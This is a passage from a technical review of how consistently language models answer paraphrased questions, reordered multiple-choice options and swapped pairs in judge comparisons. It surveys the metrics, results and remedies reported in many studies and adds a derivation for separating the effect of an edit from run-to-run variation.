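The researchers attribute the drop to 27.4 to drift. They argue that when the paraphrasing model wasn't given the answer, it wrote questions that looked similar but had a different answer. The example of nationality and ethnic background comes from their early trials. If they are right, a tester who left out the answer would have blamed the model being tested for a loss of almost ten points that the reworded questions caused.

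Showing writers the answer may also make the paraphrases easier. A writer who knows that the answer is "American" may choose words that hint at it without stating it. The researchers report seeing no paraphrase that gave the answer away, and the score of 36.4 is no higher than the score on the original questions, so there is no sign of a large advantage. But hints in some paraphrases could offset drift in others and leave the average unchanged.

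Two other effects may contribute to the gap. Exact match depends on the form of the answer, and rewording a question as "Which country was Person X from?" can change the answer from "American" to "the United States". Exact match differs by 9.0 points between the two sets of paraphrases and relaxed match by 7.0, which suggests that form accounts for a small part of the gap. The search step also matters because each paraphrase retrieves its own passages. On HotpotQA, the passages found for two paraphrases of the same question overlapped by only 46%, so a faithful paraphrase could score worse because its words were poor search terms. Drift is still the most likely main cause, but the comparison doesn't measure it separately. To measure it, annotators would have to judge both sets of paraphrases without knowing which was which.

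Providing the answer keeps accuracy stable but doesn't make the system's replies consistent. A judge compared the replies to different paraphrases of the same HotpotQA question and found that only 62.5% of the pairs agreed. When the researchers gave the model the same passages for every paraphrase, agreement rose to 71.9%, which removed about a quarter of the disagreement. A test of a chatbot with web search therefore combines the effects of changes in the search results and changes in how the model replies, unless the tester keeps the documents the same.

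### From reply to answer

The tester next reduces each reply to a form that can be compared, and the method can change the result. *PSF-Med* sorts replies into yes and no by looking for words such as "yes", "present" and "visible" or "no", "absent" and "not seen". If none of them appears, it uses the first word of the reply. It excluded the 3.2% to 8.7% of responses that fitted neither category. Word lists need to handle negation, because a simple search for "present" also matches "not present".

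*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* compares the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply and records the higher-scoring word as the answer, without reading any text. This always produces an answer, even when the model would have written that it couldn't tell.

Faghih and colleagues had four judges grade each free-form reply to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They accepted a grade only if at least three judges agreed, including the two stronger ones, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. Like the P_C score, these grades miss changes from one wrong answer to another. For the mathematics sets, they therefore also ran an analysis that treated each wrong number as a separate answer, which found variation that the grades had missed.

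### Results on facts and mathematics

Besides TruthfulQA and GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows question-level flip rates for five of their models. A question counts as flipped if any two of its wordings received different grades.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
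| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 28.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 32.9% | 36.4% | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.2% | 29.9% | 28.5% | 31.8% |

Llama-3.1 8B had an inconsistency rate of only 4.2% on SimpleQA because it almost never tried to answer. A model that always says "Yes" would be consistent for a similar reason. In a related test on part of the same benchmark, Llama-3.1 8B declined to answer 95.3% of the questions.

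GPT-4.1 flipped on 15.1% of the GSM8K questions, but its answer to the original wording differed from the majority answer on only 3.1%. So on most of the questions where it flipped, one or a few paraphrases produced a different answer while the rest agreed. A few paraphrases that accidentally changed a question's meaning would also produce isolated flips, so 15.1% is probably somewhat too high.

Larger Qwen-3 models were more stable than smaller ones on average, and turning on reasoning improved both accuracy and stability, but neither larger size nor reasoning eliminated flips.

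### Results on medical images

*PSF-Med* contains 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 paraphrases. On the American images, flip rates ranged from 3.3% for a version of MedGemma-4B with extra training to 36.8% for RadFM. The paper defines a flip rate per question but labels these results as rates per paraphrase, so they are hard to compare with other studies. The two definitions compared above had a correlation of 0.94, so the ranking of the models would probably stay the same under a different definition, but the percentages would change.

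The flip rate depended heavily on the kind of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6–8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence changed 10–15%. Changing how the question asks about presence, for example from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25–35%. These last two questions are arguably not quite equivalent, although the researchers regard them as such, because a faint shadow may count as a sign of a disease without being enough to say that the disease is there. Some of the highest flip rates may therefore come from slight shifts in meaning that a yes/no check would miss.

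A low flip rate can also mean that a model is ignoring the image. The researchers replaced the X-rays with plain grey images and asked the same questions about whether a finding was present. MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before in 85.0% of cases, and the smaller MedGemma-4B did so in 66.4%. The larger model also had the lower flip rate on these questions, 9.4% against 18.2%. At least some of its stability seems to come from answering using the text alone.

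*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* asks whether a tester can predict flips without writing any paraphrases. If a model gives "Yes" the probability p and "No" the rest, the entropy of its answer is

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the model is evenly split between the two answers, and falls to 0.20 when it gives one of them a probability of 95%. A small change in wording should change the answer more easily when the two options are almost equally likely. The study tested this on 861 questions with about five paraphrases each, using a version of MedGemma-4B with extra training for consistency. In randomly chosen pairs of one question that flipped and one that didn't, the question that flipped had the higher entropy 82% of the time. The flip rate was 12.1% overall, and 5.7% after setting aside the fifth of the questions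 with the highest entropy. The method worked about as well on a second model.

The extra training cut the 74% flip rate mentioned earlier to 13% and raised accuracy by 12.7 points, to 91.4%. But accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.6% on a smaller set of images from the hospital whose data the model was trained on.

In this study, drift explains little of the 13% flip rate. Of the 4,251 paraphrases, 750 changed what the question asked about the finding, as in "Can you rule out X?" Removing these and another 107 that reversed the question through negation only reduced the number of questions with a flip from 114 to 104. But the model must have given the same answer to many of the 750 even though the question had changed, and a flip rate counts those answers as consistent.

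### Results on opinions

Opinion questions have no answer key, so a tester can measure only consistency. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, wrote five paraphrases for each of 200 opinion questions and had people validate them. They required five models to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" under deterministic settings. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent but disagreed with the other models more often.

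Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that training for desired behaviour and the design of a model's reasoning matter more than its size. A model with 70 billion parameters was among the least stable, which fits this view. But the five models come from different companies and differ in many ways, including age and training data, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

### Are the flips a product of the scoring?

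Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They single out two common methods, rigid matching and likelihood scoring. Rigid matching compares the reply with a reference answer or looks for an answer in a fixed format, so it can mark a correct reply as wrong for using different words. In likelihood scoring, which applies to multiple-choice questions, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. This may differ from what the model would have written.

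Researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates. The templates changed the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer, but kept the content of the question. The researchers scored the results by the usual methods and with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that compared each written reply with the correct answer.

The difference was sometimes large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, likelihood scoring put Gemma-2's accuracy between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible for 12 scores with so small a standard deviation. It may be a typo for 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable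 under the judge, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92, up from 0.30. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced similar scores.

Rule-based scoring worked well when the rules were good. On mathematics problems, where software could recognise equivalent expressions, it produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* also supports the criticism of likelihood scoring. It trained one model on English text and another on the same material in Spanish. Likelihood scoring on ARC-Easy put the English model 5.3 points ahead, but when both had to write their answers, the English model scored 33.1% and the Spanish model 33.2%. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points for the smallest models. Some increase was expected, since picking the most favourable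 wording can hardly lower a score, but its size shows how much the score depends on the wording of the option.

The objection is weaker against flips than against swings in accuracy. Hua and colleagues mainly measured accuracy and rankings, which can stay the same while answers change in both directions. For each of six benchmarks, human annotators also graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. This is a question-level flip rate of 27%, and it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely varied when the judge graded its answers, but the model changed between right and wrong on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions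 in the annotated sample. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it did so on 48%.

These human grades loosely match the flip rates from reworded questions. For GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, the grades imply that 12% of questions flipped, while Faghih and colleagues found 18%. On mathematics, the grades imply 32%, compared with their 7.5%. Samples of 50 questions are small, and the two studies used different edits and problems.

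Tests with a small set of allowed answers avoid most of the matching problem, because "Yes" and "No" are not two ways of expressing the same answer, and neither are two different numbers. Flips still occur on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, and in *PSF-Med*, which takes yes/no answers from written replies. The 13% in the study of predictive entropy is less independent evidence, because it comes from the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" and so resembles likelihood scoring. The objection explains many of the large swings in benchmark accuracy, but not changes between answers that plainly conflict.

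### Training against flips

Training a model only to give matching answers can ruin its accuracy, as happened to BERT-base and MedGemma-4B in the experiments above. The study that used HotpotQA got better results by rewarding a model when its replies to different paraphrases resembled each other. Without using any correct answers, this method raised a small model's exact match on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 42.0% to 51.5%. On longer answers to a different question set, consistency rose by about six points, while accuracy, as graded by a judge, fell from 61% to 59%.

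Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use the majority answer as a substitute for an answer key. For each training question, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question in every available prompt format.
2. If more than half of the formats lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise the method skips the question.
3. Training raises the probability of the target answer in every format.
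4. Training also pulls the formats that disagreed, or that supported the target with little confidence, towards the probabilities found in the most confident majority formats.

In the example from the previous section, Q3 received three "Yes" answers and two "No" answers, so training would push the model towards answering "Yes" to all five wordings. If "Yes" is correct, the model becomes both more consistent and more accurate. If "Yes" is wrong, the model learns to give the wrong answer more consistently. The method therefore relies on the majority answer usually being right.

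Hejabi and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 prompt formats each. Agreement between formats rose by 11.62 percentage points on average. They measured correctness with F1, which in classification tasks combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. F1 rose by 8.94 points on average and improved on nine of the 11 datasets. Most of this gain came from training on the majority answer, which raised F1 by 8.36 points without the additional pull in step 4. An older method that draws all formats towards their average raised F1 by 1.40 points and slightly lowered agreement.

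The improvement partly carried over to new datasets and formats. The researchers trained models for consistency on one dataset and tested them on another in 80 combinations. F1 was higher than the original model's in 74 of them, but agreement was higher in only 64. They also trained with only 5 or 10 of the formats and tested on the ones they had held back. Agreement and F1 both rose on these unseen formats, and they rose more when training included more formats.

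Hejabi and colleagues determined the model's answers by likelihood scoring, the method Hua and colleagues criticise. Some of the gain may therefore come from more stable probabilities for the listed options, and the experiment does not show how much of it would appear in answers the model writes itself.

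## Testing with reordered options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question keeps every word the same, so the tester can compare the chosen options directly, without checking whether the edit changed the meaning, as they would after rewording the question. Much of the research goes back to two papers from 2023. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues studied models that answer multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues studied models that judge which of two responses is better.

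Reordering can still change the meaning if an option refers to other options. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end of the list, and "Both A and B" becomes a different answer when A and B label different options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) sampled 1,140 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects, and found 78 with an option such as "all of the above" or "none of the above". They kept these questions when they calculated flip rates, so a small part of each rate may come from reorderings that changed the question. A tester can avoid the problem by leaving such questions out.

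### The procedure

A reordering test works as follows:

1. Write the options in several orders, with the letters A, B, C and D always running down the list in the same way.
2. Give the model each version and record the letter it picks.
3. Translate each letter back into the option that stood beside it.
4. Compare the options. If they are not all the same, the model has flipped on that question.

In this example, a model answers "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" under four orders.

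| A | B | C | D | Letter picked | Option picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | A | Mercury |
| Mars | Mercury | Venus | Earth | B | Mercury |
| Earth | Mars | Mercury | Venus | C | Mercury |
| Venus | Earth | Mars | Mercury | A | Venus |

The first three letters differ but all stand for Mercury, so only the last answer departs from the others.

As with reworded questions, the result depends on whether the tester reads the written reply or the first-token probabilities. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers from Gemma and Llama 2 were less biased towards particular option letters than first-token answers, even after a correction for that bias.

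### Choosing the orders

A list of K options has K! possible orders, which is 24 for four options but more than 3.6 million for ten. Most testers therefore use only a subset of the orders.

| Orders tested | Requests, 4 options | Requests, 10 options | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and reversed | 2 | 2 | Each option appears in at most two positions |
| Cyclic rotations | 4 | 10 | Each option appears once in every position, but mostly beside the same neighbours |
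| All orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Every arrangement |

With positions numbered from 0, rotation s moves the option in position j to position (j + s) mod K. The planets above are rotated this way. Ok and colleagues point out that a flip rate over rotations is a lower bound on the rate over all orders, because rotations are only some of the possible orders. With two options, the three schemes are identical.

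Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, used a variation on cyclic rotation to test decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single pass instead of writing a reply. For each question with K options, they drew a random set of K orders in which each option still takes every position once, but the options next to it also change. This takes the same amount of compute as cyclic rotation.

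Testing all orders is feasible for short lists. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tamba tested every order with four models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Very accurate models can flip on only a few questions. For example, with four rotations and 98% accuracy, the limit that Ok and colleagues derived allows at most 8% of questions to flip.

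### RStd and flips that cancel out

A flip rate counts changed answers but doesn't show whether the model favours particular positions. RStd does, by comparing the model's recall across the positions of the correct option. For four options, the definition in *Look at the Text* amounts to

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{p} \left(r_p-\bar r\right)^2}$$

The sum covers the four positions A to D. For each position p, the recall r_p is the share of questions with the correct option at p that the model gets right, and r̄ is the average of the four recalls. Zheng and colleagues proposed RStd because counting how often a model picks each letter can be misleading. If more of a benchmark's correct answers are at C, an unbiased model will pick C more often.

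A model can flip on every question and still have an RStd of zero:

| Question | Correct option at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Q2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Q3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Q4 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The flip rate is 100%, but the model makes one error at each position, so the recalls are equal. If the model instead gets all four questions wrong when the correct option is at D and right otherwise, its accuracy is still 75% and its flip rate is still 100%. However, recall is now 100% for A, B and C and 0% for D, and RStd is 43.3 percentage points.

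Ok and colleagues show that when every option takes every position equally often, RStd is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{RStd} = F_Q \times \text{std}(h)$$

F_Q is the question-level flip rate. The second number is the standard deviation of h, the accuracy for each position of the correct option, measured only on questions that flip. Questions that never flip are left out because they affect the accuracy at every position equally. A low RStd can therefore mean that few answers flip, or that many flip without favouring any position. Ok and colleagues derive a similar formula, which needs no answer key, for how unevenly a model picks the letters. Two of their combinations of model and benchmark scored nearly the same on that measure, although one had many flips with a mild preference for certain letters and the other had few flips with a strong preference.

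RStd is harder to interpret when the tester uses only one order, as in its original form, because the score for each position then comes from different questions. Hanna and Feng tested a method that shows the model one option at a time, so the options have no position. GPT-4.1 mini still had an RStd of 3.20 on MMLU, partly because 41 questions had a correct answer of the "all of the above" type, and 37 of those answers were at D. Without these 41 questions, accuracy at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%. For their other methods, Hanna and Feng pooled the answers from all rotations, so each question counts once at every position.

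### Hanna and Feng's comparison

Hanna and Feng tested four models at temperature 0 on the 1,140 MMLU questions and on 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each model answered every rotation of every question twice, first with only a letter and then after brief written reasoning. The table shows the MMLU results, with the value for direct answers to the left of each arrow and the value for answers with reasoning to the right. Accuracy is for the original option order.

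| Model | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 → 89.1 | 20.3 → 13.1 | 2.02 → 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 → 86.8 | 22.5 → 21.3 | 0.42 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 → 75.3 | 31.2 → 33.8 | 2.29 → 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 → 65.6 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 5.56 → 0.81 |

Reasoning made Llama more accurate and almost removed its differences between positions, but Llama still flipped on more than half of the questions. A tester who looked only at RStd would have concluded that reasoning had nearly solved the problem. For GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning improved all three measures.

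Flips were rarer on ARC-Challenge, where flip rates for direct answers ranged from 6.1% for GPT-4.1 mini to 30.0% for Llama. Reasoning raised Claude's rate there from 8.4% to 11.0% but barely changed its accuracy.

Hanna and Feng also gave each model the same prompt four times for 100 questions from each benchmark, to measure how often its answers changed. On the MMLU questions, direct answers varied on none for GPT-4.1 mini, one for Qwen, three for Claude and ten for Llama. With reasoning, the counts rose to four for GPT-4.1 mini, 21 for Qwen, 12 for Claude and 27 for Llama. These figures are a rough baseline for the test with four rotations, which also collects four answers per question.

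The baseline suggests that most flips in the direct answers came from the order of the options. With reasoning, random variation could explain a large share of the flips for Qwen and Llama. Subtracting the flip rate for repeated runs in the same order leaves Llama with about 45 percentage points of flips for direct answers and 26 with reasoning. Reasoning may therefore have made Llama less sensitive to order but its answers more random, which would leave the total almost unchanged. These estimates are rough because the sample had only 100 questions and Hanna and Feng repeated only the original order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), a study of 18 models that handle both images and text, includes this subtraction in its main measure of order sensitivity.

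Hanna and Feng also tested two-stage prompting, in which the model first answers without seeing the options and is then asked in a second request to pick the option that best matches its answer. On MMLU, this cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% without a clear change in accuracy. But Hanna and Feng generated the first answer once and reordered the options only in the second request, so the flip rate leaves out any variation in the first answer. The reasoning condition, by contrast, includes new reasoning for every rotation. On ARC-Challenge, two-stage prompting raised Llama's flip rate by 6.3 points and lowered its accuracy by 7.3 points, although Llama ran on a different service for the two-stage tests, which may have contributed.

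An extreme version replaced the second request with a program that matched the text of the first answer to the options. The order of the options could no longer affect the result, so the flip rate was zero, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell to 46.7%.

### Judges that compare two responses

A judge that compares two responses chooses between two options, so swapping them once covers every order. If it picks the response listed first both before and after the swap, it has chosen a different response each time.

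Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdict changed when the two responses were swapped. ChatGPT's verdicts changed in 82.5% of cases in one comparison between chatbots and 52.5% in another. GPT-4's verdicts changed less often, but it still tended to favour the first response. It judged Vicuna-13B the winner over ChatGPT in 51.3% of cases when Vicuna's response came first and in 23.8% when it came second. Verdicts changed less often when the two responses differed more in quality.

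*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie when the judge's verdict changes after the two answers are swapped, which is the simplest way to handle the conflict. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of requests. Recording conflicts as ties also mixes pairs that the judge rates as equally good with pairs where its choice depends on position.

If the judge says how much better a response is, the tester can separate the two influences. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2, when the response in slot A is much better, to −2, when the response in slot B is. Let q be the judge's preference for a given response and b its preference for slot A. The verdict is v₁ when the response is in slot A and v₂ when it is in slot B:

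$$v_1 = q + b, \qquad v_2 = -q + b$$

$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

Suppose the judge gives +2 when the response is in slot A and 0, a tie, after the swap. Then q and b are both 1, so the judge slightly prefers the response and slightly favours slot A. Recording a tie would discard the preference for the response. The calculation assumes equal steps on the scale and is less reliable near the ends, where the judge cannot go beyond +2 or −2.

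Recent studies disagree on how large the bias is, partly because they measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the win rate of the response shown first, taken over both orders, was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, and reasoning models and the most capable models generally had smaller gaps. Like RStd, this measure misses conflicts that cancel out. A judge would score zero if it picked the response shown first in both orders on half of the pairs and the response shown second in both orders on the other half.

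The favoured slot can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model judged pairs of summaries and gave conflicting verdicts on 329 pairs when their order was swapped. It picked the second slot both times on 273 of these pairs and the first slot both times on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs and picked the second slot both times on 794. The prompts and materials differed between the studies, so a tester cannot assume a correction fitted to one task will suit another.

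The measured flip rate also depends on how the tester reads the verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) collected 924 pairs on which a judge did not begin its reply with a verdict. After a swap, 89.7% of the verdicts flipped when they were taken from the probabilities of the first token, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to write its reply. Both figures describe only these selected pairs, so neither is a general flip rate. The judges' accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions, so checking accuracy would usually not have revealed the difference.

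### Longer lists and multi-step tasks

Flips become more common as the list of options grows. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to pick the intent behind messages from bank customers, and shuffled the options once per question. The share of changed answers rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty, and from 5.3% to 18.7% on a task with newsgroup posts. The two-option figures may be somewhat low, because a random shuffle leaves two options in place half the time unless the tester rules that out.

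Uncertainty seems to explain much of the increase. Huang and colleagues also had the model rate each option alone, so that order could not affect their measure of its certainty. With twenty options, the flip rate was 7% on questions where the top option had at least 99.9% of the probability, and more than a third where it had less than 80%. As the list grew from two options to twenty, the share of questions on which the top option had less than 90% rose from 7% to 24%. When an answer flipped, at least one of the two answers was among the model's top three options in over 90% of cases. Extra options therefore mostly add alternatives that the model rates almost as highly as its top option.

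Liu and colleagues found much larger effects. They divided the share of questions a model got right under every tested order by its average accuracy. For OpenAI's Decisions API, this ratio was 97.8% with four options and 44.2% with 151. However, they tested as many orders as there were options, so the model had 151 chances to fail on the longer list and only four on the shorter one. This inflates the drop, just as extra paraphrases would. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using one shuffle at every length.

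Small effects also accumulate when a model makes a series of choices. Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models on 190 web tasks of at least five steps, such as filling in forms. Under the worst order, the most robust model, Mammoth 27B, kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step but 53.8% by the fifth. This is close to the 55% (0.888⁵) that would remain if each step independently kept 88.8%. Eight of the ten models kept less than half. By the tenth step, two orderings of the options led nine of the models along different paths more than half of the time.

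### Reducing the effect of order

The most direct remedy is to ask the question in several orders and combine the answers. With four options, voting over rotations takes four requests instead of one. In Hanna and Feng's tests on MMLU, voting raised Llama's accuracy on direct answers from 59.1% to 61.9% but GPT-4.1 mini's only from 81.8% to 82.1%. Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, and the answers to about a third of the flipping questions stopped flipping. Some of these became stable only because the model consistently chose the same wrong option.

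Averaging a model's answers over rotations of the options doesn't guarantee a stable result, because the set of rotations depends on the order the tester starts with. In Huang and colleagues' tests of two open models, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of single answers and 9.3% of answers averaged over rotations.

PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, tries to correct for position bias without repeating every question. The tester gives the model a small sample, typically 5% of the questions, in several orders and estimates how much probability each letter receives whatever option stands beside it. This estimate is called the prior. For every other question, the tester divides the model's probability for each letter by the prior for that letter and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

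$$P_{\text{corrected}}(\text{option}) \propto \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(\text{its letter})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{its letter})}$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 55% and B 45%, but the prior is 60% for A and 40% for B. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.92 for A and 1.13 for B, so the corrected answer is B, with a probability of 55% after rescaling. The method takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and only removes a preference that all questions share. Ok and colleagues found that such corrections made flips lean less towards particular letters but removed almost none of the flips.

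Liu and colleagues compared PriDe with other remedies on their own 1.7-billion-parameter decision model. The table gives averages over seven datasets. The drop is the difference between average accuracy and the share of questions the model got right under every tested order, so a drop of zero means that reordering the options made no difference.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Cost of each answer |
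|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9 | 10.4 | One pass |
| PriDe | 67.9 | 12.5 | One pass, after estimating the prior |
| Training on shuffled options, two rounds | 68.6 | 9.8 | One pass |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | Eight passes |
| Encoding each option separately | 60.5 | 0.0 | Same number of tokens, but slower |
| Shortlist, then rotations | 68.5 | 0.0 | 14 to 32 times the tokens |
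| Order-invariant attention, with training | 67.9 | 0.0 | One pass |
| Order-invariant attention, without retraining | 66.8 | 0.0 | One pass |

PriDe made the drop larger, mostly on the three smallest datasets, where the sample for estimating the prior was tiny. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's sensitivity came mainly from effects specific to each question, which fits what Ok and colleagues found.

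Order-invariant attention changes how the model reads the options so that their order cannot affect its answer. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text when it processes a token. Normally, the tokens of option C can draw on options A and B. In tree attention, the version Liu and colleagues tested, each option can draw only on the question and its own text, and all options are numbered as if they started at the same place. The model compares the options only at the end. On MMLU-Pro questions, the typical response time rose only from 35.5 to 38.7 milliseconds. But the tester must be able to modify the model, so this method does not work for models available only through an API.

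In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) report a similar result for Laya, a small decision model that flipped on 25.8% of 951 questions. Further training with shuffled options reduced this to 7.2%, but the same training without shuffling reduced it to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from the additional training. With a layout that isolates the options from one another, the rate was 0.5%. Another language model wrote the questions and the correct answers, so the accuracy figures are less certain than the flip rates.

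Scoring each option alone also removes the effect of order, and it works with any model that can return a score. Hanna and Feng showed the model the question with one option at a time, asked for a score from 0 to 100 and chose the option with the highest score. The method takes one request per option, and it improved accuracy in only three of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Options often tied, and on 21.2% of the MMLU questions the tie-break decided whether Llama's answer was correct. The method also does poorly on questions with options that refer to other options. On the 78 such MMLU questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 75.6% when it saw the whole list.

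Runoff, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, scores each option separately, but only to draw up a shortlist. The model then compares the shortlisted options in every rotation, starting from their ranking by score, so the original order doesn't affect the result. Shuffling the options changed none of Runoff's answers on the two open models. With twenty options, Runoff ran three to four times faster than averaging over all rotations, and its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 74.5% for averaging. It was less accurate on harder reasoning questions, where the shortlist more often left out the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% with Runoff and 53.1% with averaging over all rotations.

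## Separating the effect of an edit from random variation

A flip rate counts every changed answer, including those that would have changed if the tester had sent the original prompt again. To find out how much an edit contributes to the flip rate, the tester has to measure this variation and remove it.

### Variation at temperature 0

Hosted models often return different text for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the lack of random sampling should make the output identical. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent each prompt twice to 25 judges, 24 of them at temperature 0. The two answers matched at least 99% of the time in about a third of the combinations of judge and task, but one DeepSeek model gave the same summary the same rating only 63% of the time.

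The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's token scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits of the scores.

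Many engineers assumed that the order varies because graphics processors run many calculations at once and finish them unpredictably. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. The post instead blames the way services group requests:

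1. A service collects requests from many users into a batch and processes them together.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
3. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which changes the last digits of the scores.
4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one comes out on top, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

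*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can therefore be deterministic for a given batch and still vary for the user, because the user doesn't control who else is using the service. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since a seed controls only the random draws. A forum summary of the experiment, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies. With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

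Services can also change in other ways between two requests. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice such changes. Rounding differences matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. Consistent with this, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service produced outputs that diverged at only a few token positions. A long reply has more such positions than a one-word answer, so reasoning should make repeated answers less stable even at temperature 0.

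The timing of the repeats matters too. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, warn that measuring variation only on quiet evenings may miss what happens under heavy load. If the tester sends all the original prompts at night and all the paraphrases during the day, a difference in load could look like an effect of rewording. Sending originals, paraphrases and repeats in random order avoids this problem.

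### Subtracting the repeat baseline

Suppose a model gives answer k with probability $p_k$ under the original wording and $q_k$ under a paraphrase. Two independent answers, one to each wording, are both k with probability $p_k q_k$. The expected disagreement between the wordings is therefore

$$D_{pq} = 1 - \sum_k p_k q_k$$

By the same reasoning, two answers to the original disagree with probability $D_{pp} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, and two answers to the paraphrase disagree with probability $D_{qq} = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. Subtracting the average of these two repeat rates from the disagreement between wordings gives

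$$D_{pq} - \frac{D_{pp} + D_{qq}}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k^2 - \sum_k p_k q_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

This excess disagreement is zero if the two wordings produce the same probabilities, however random the answers are, and positive otherwise.

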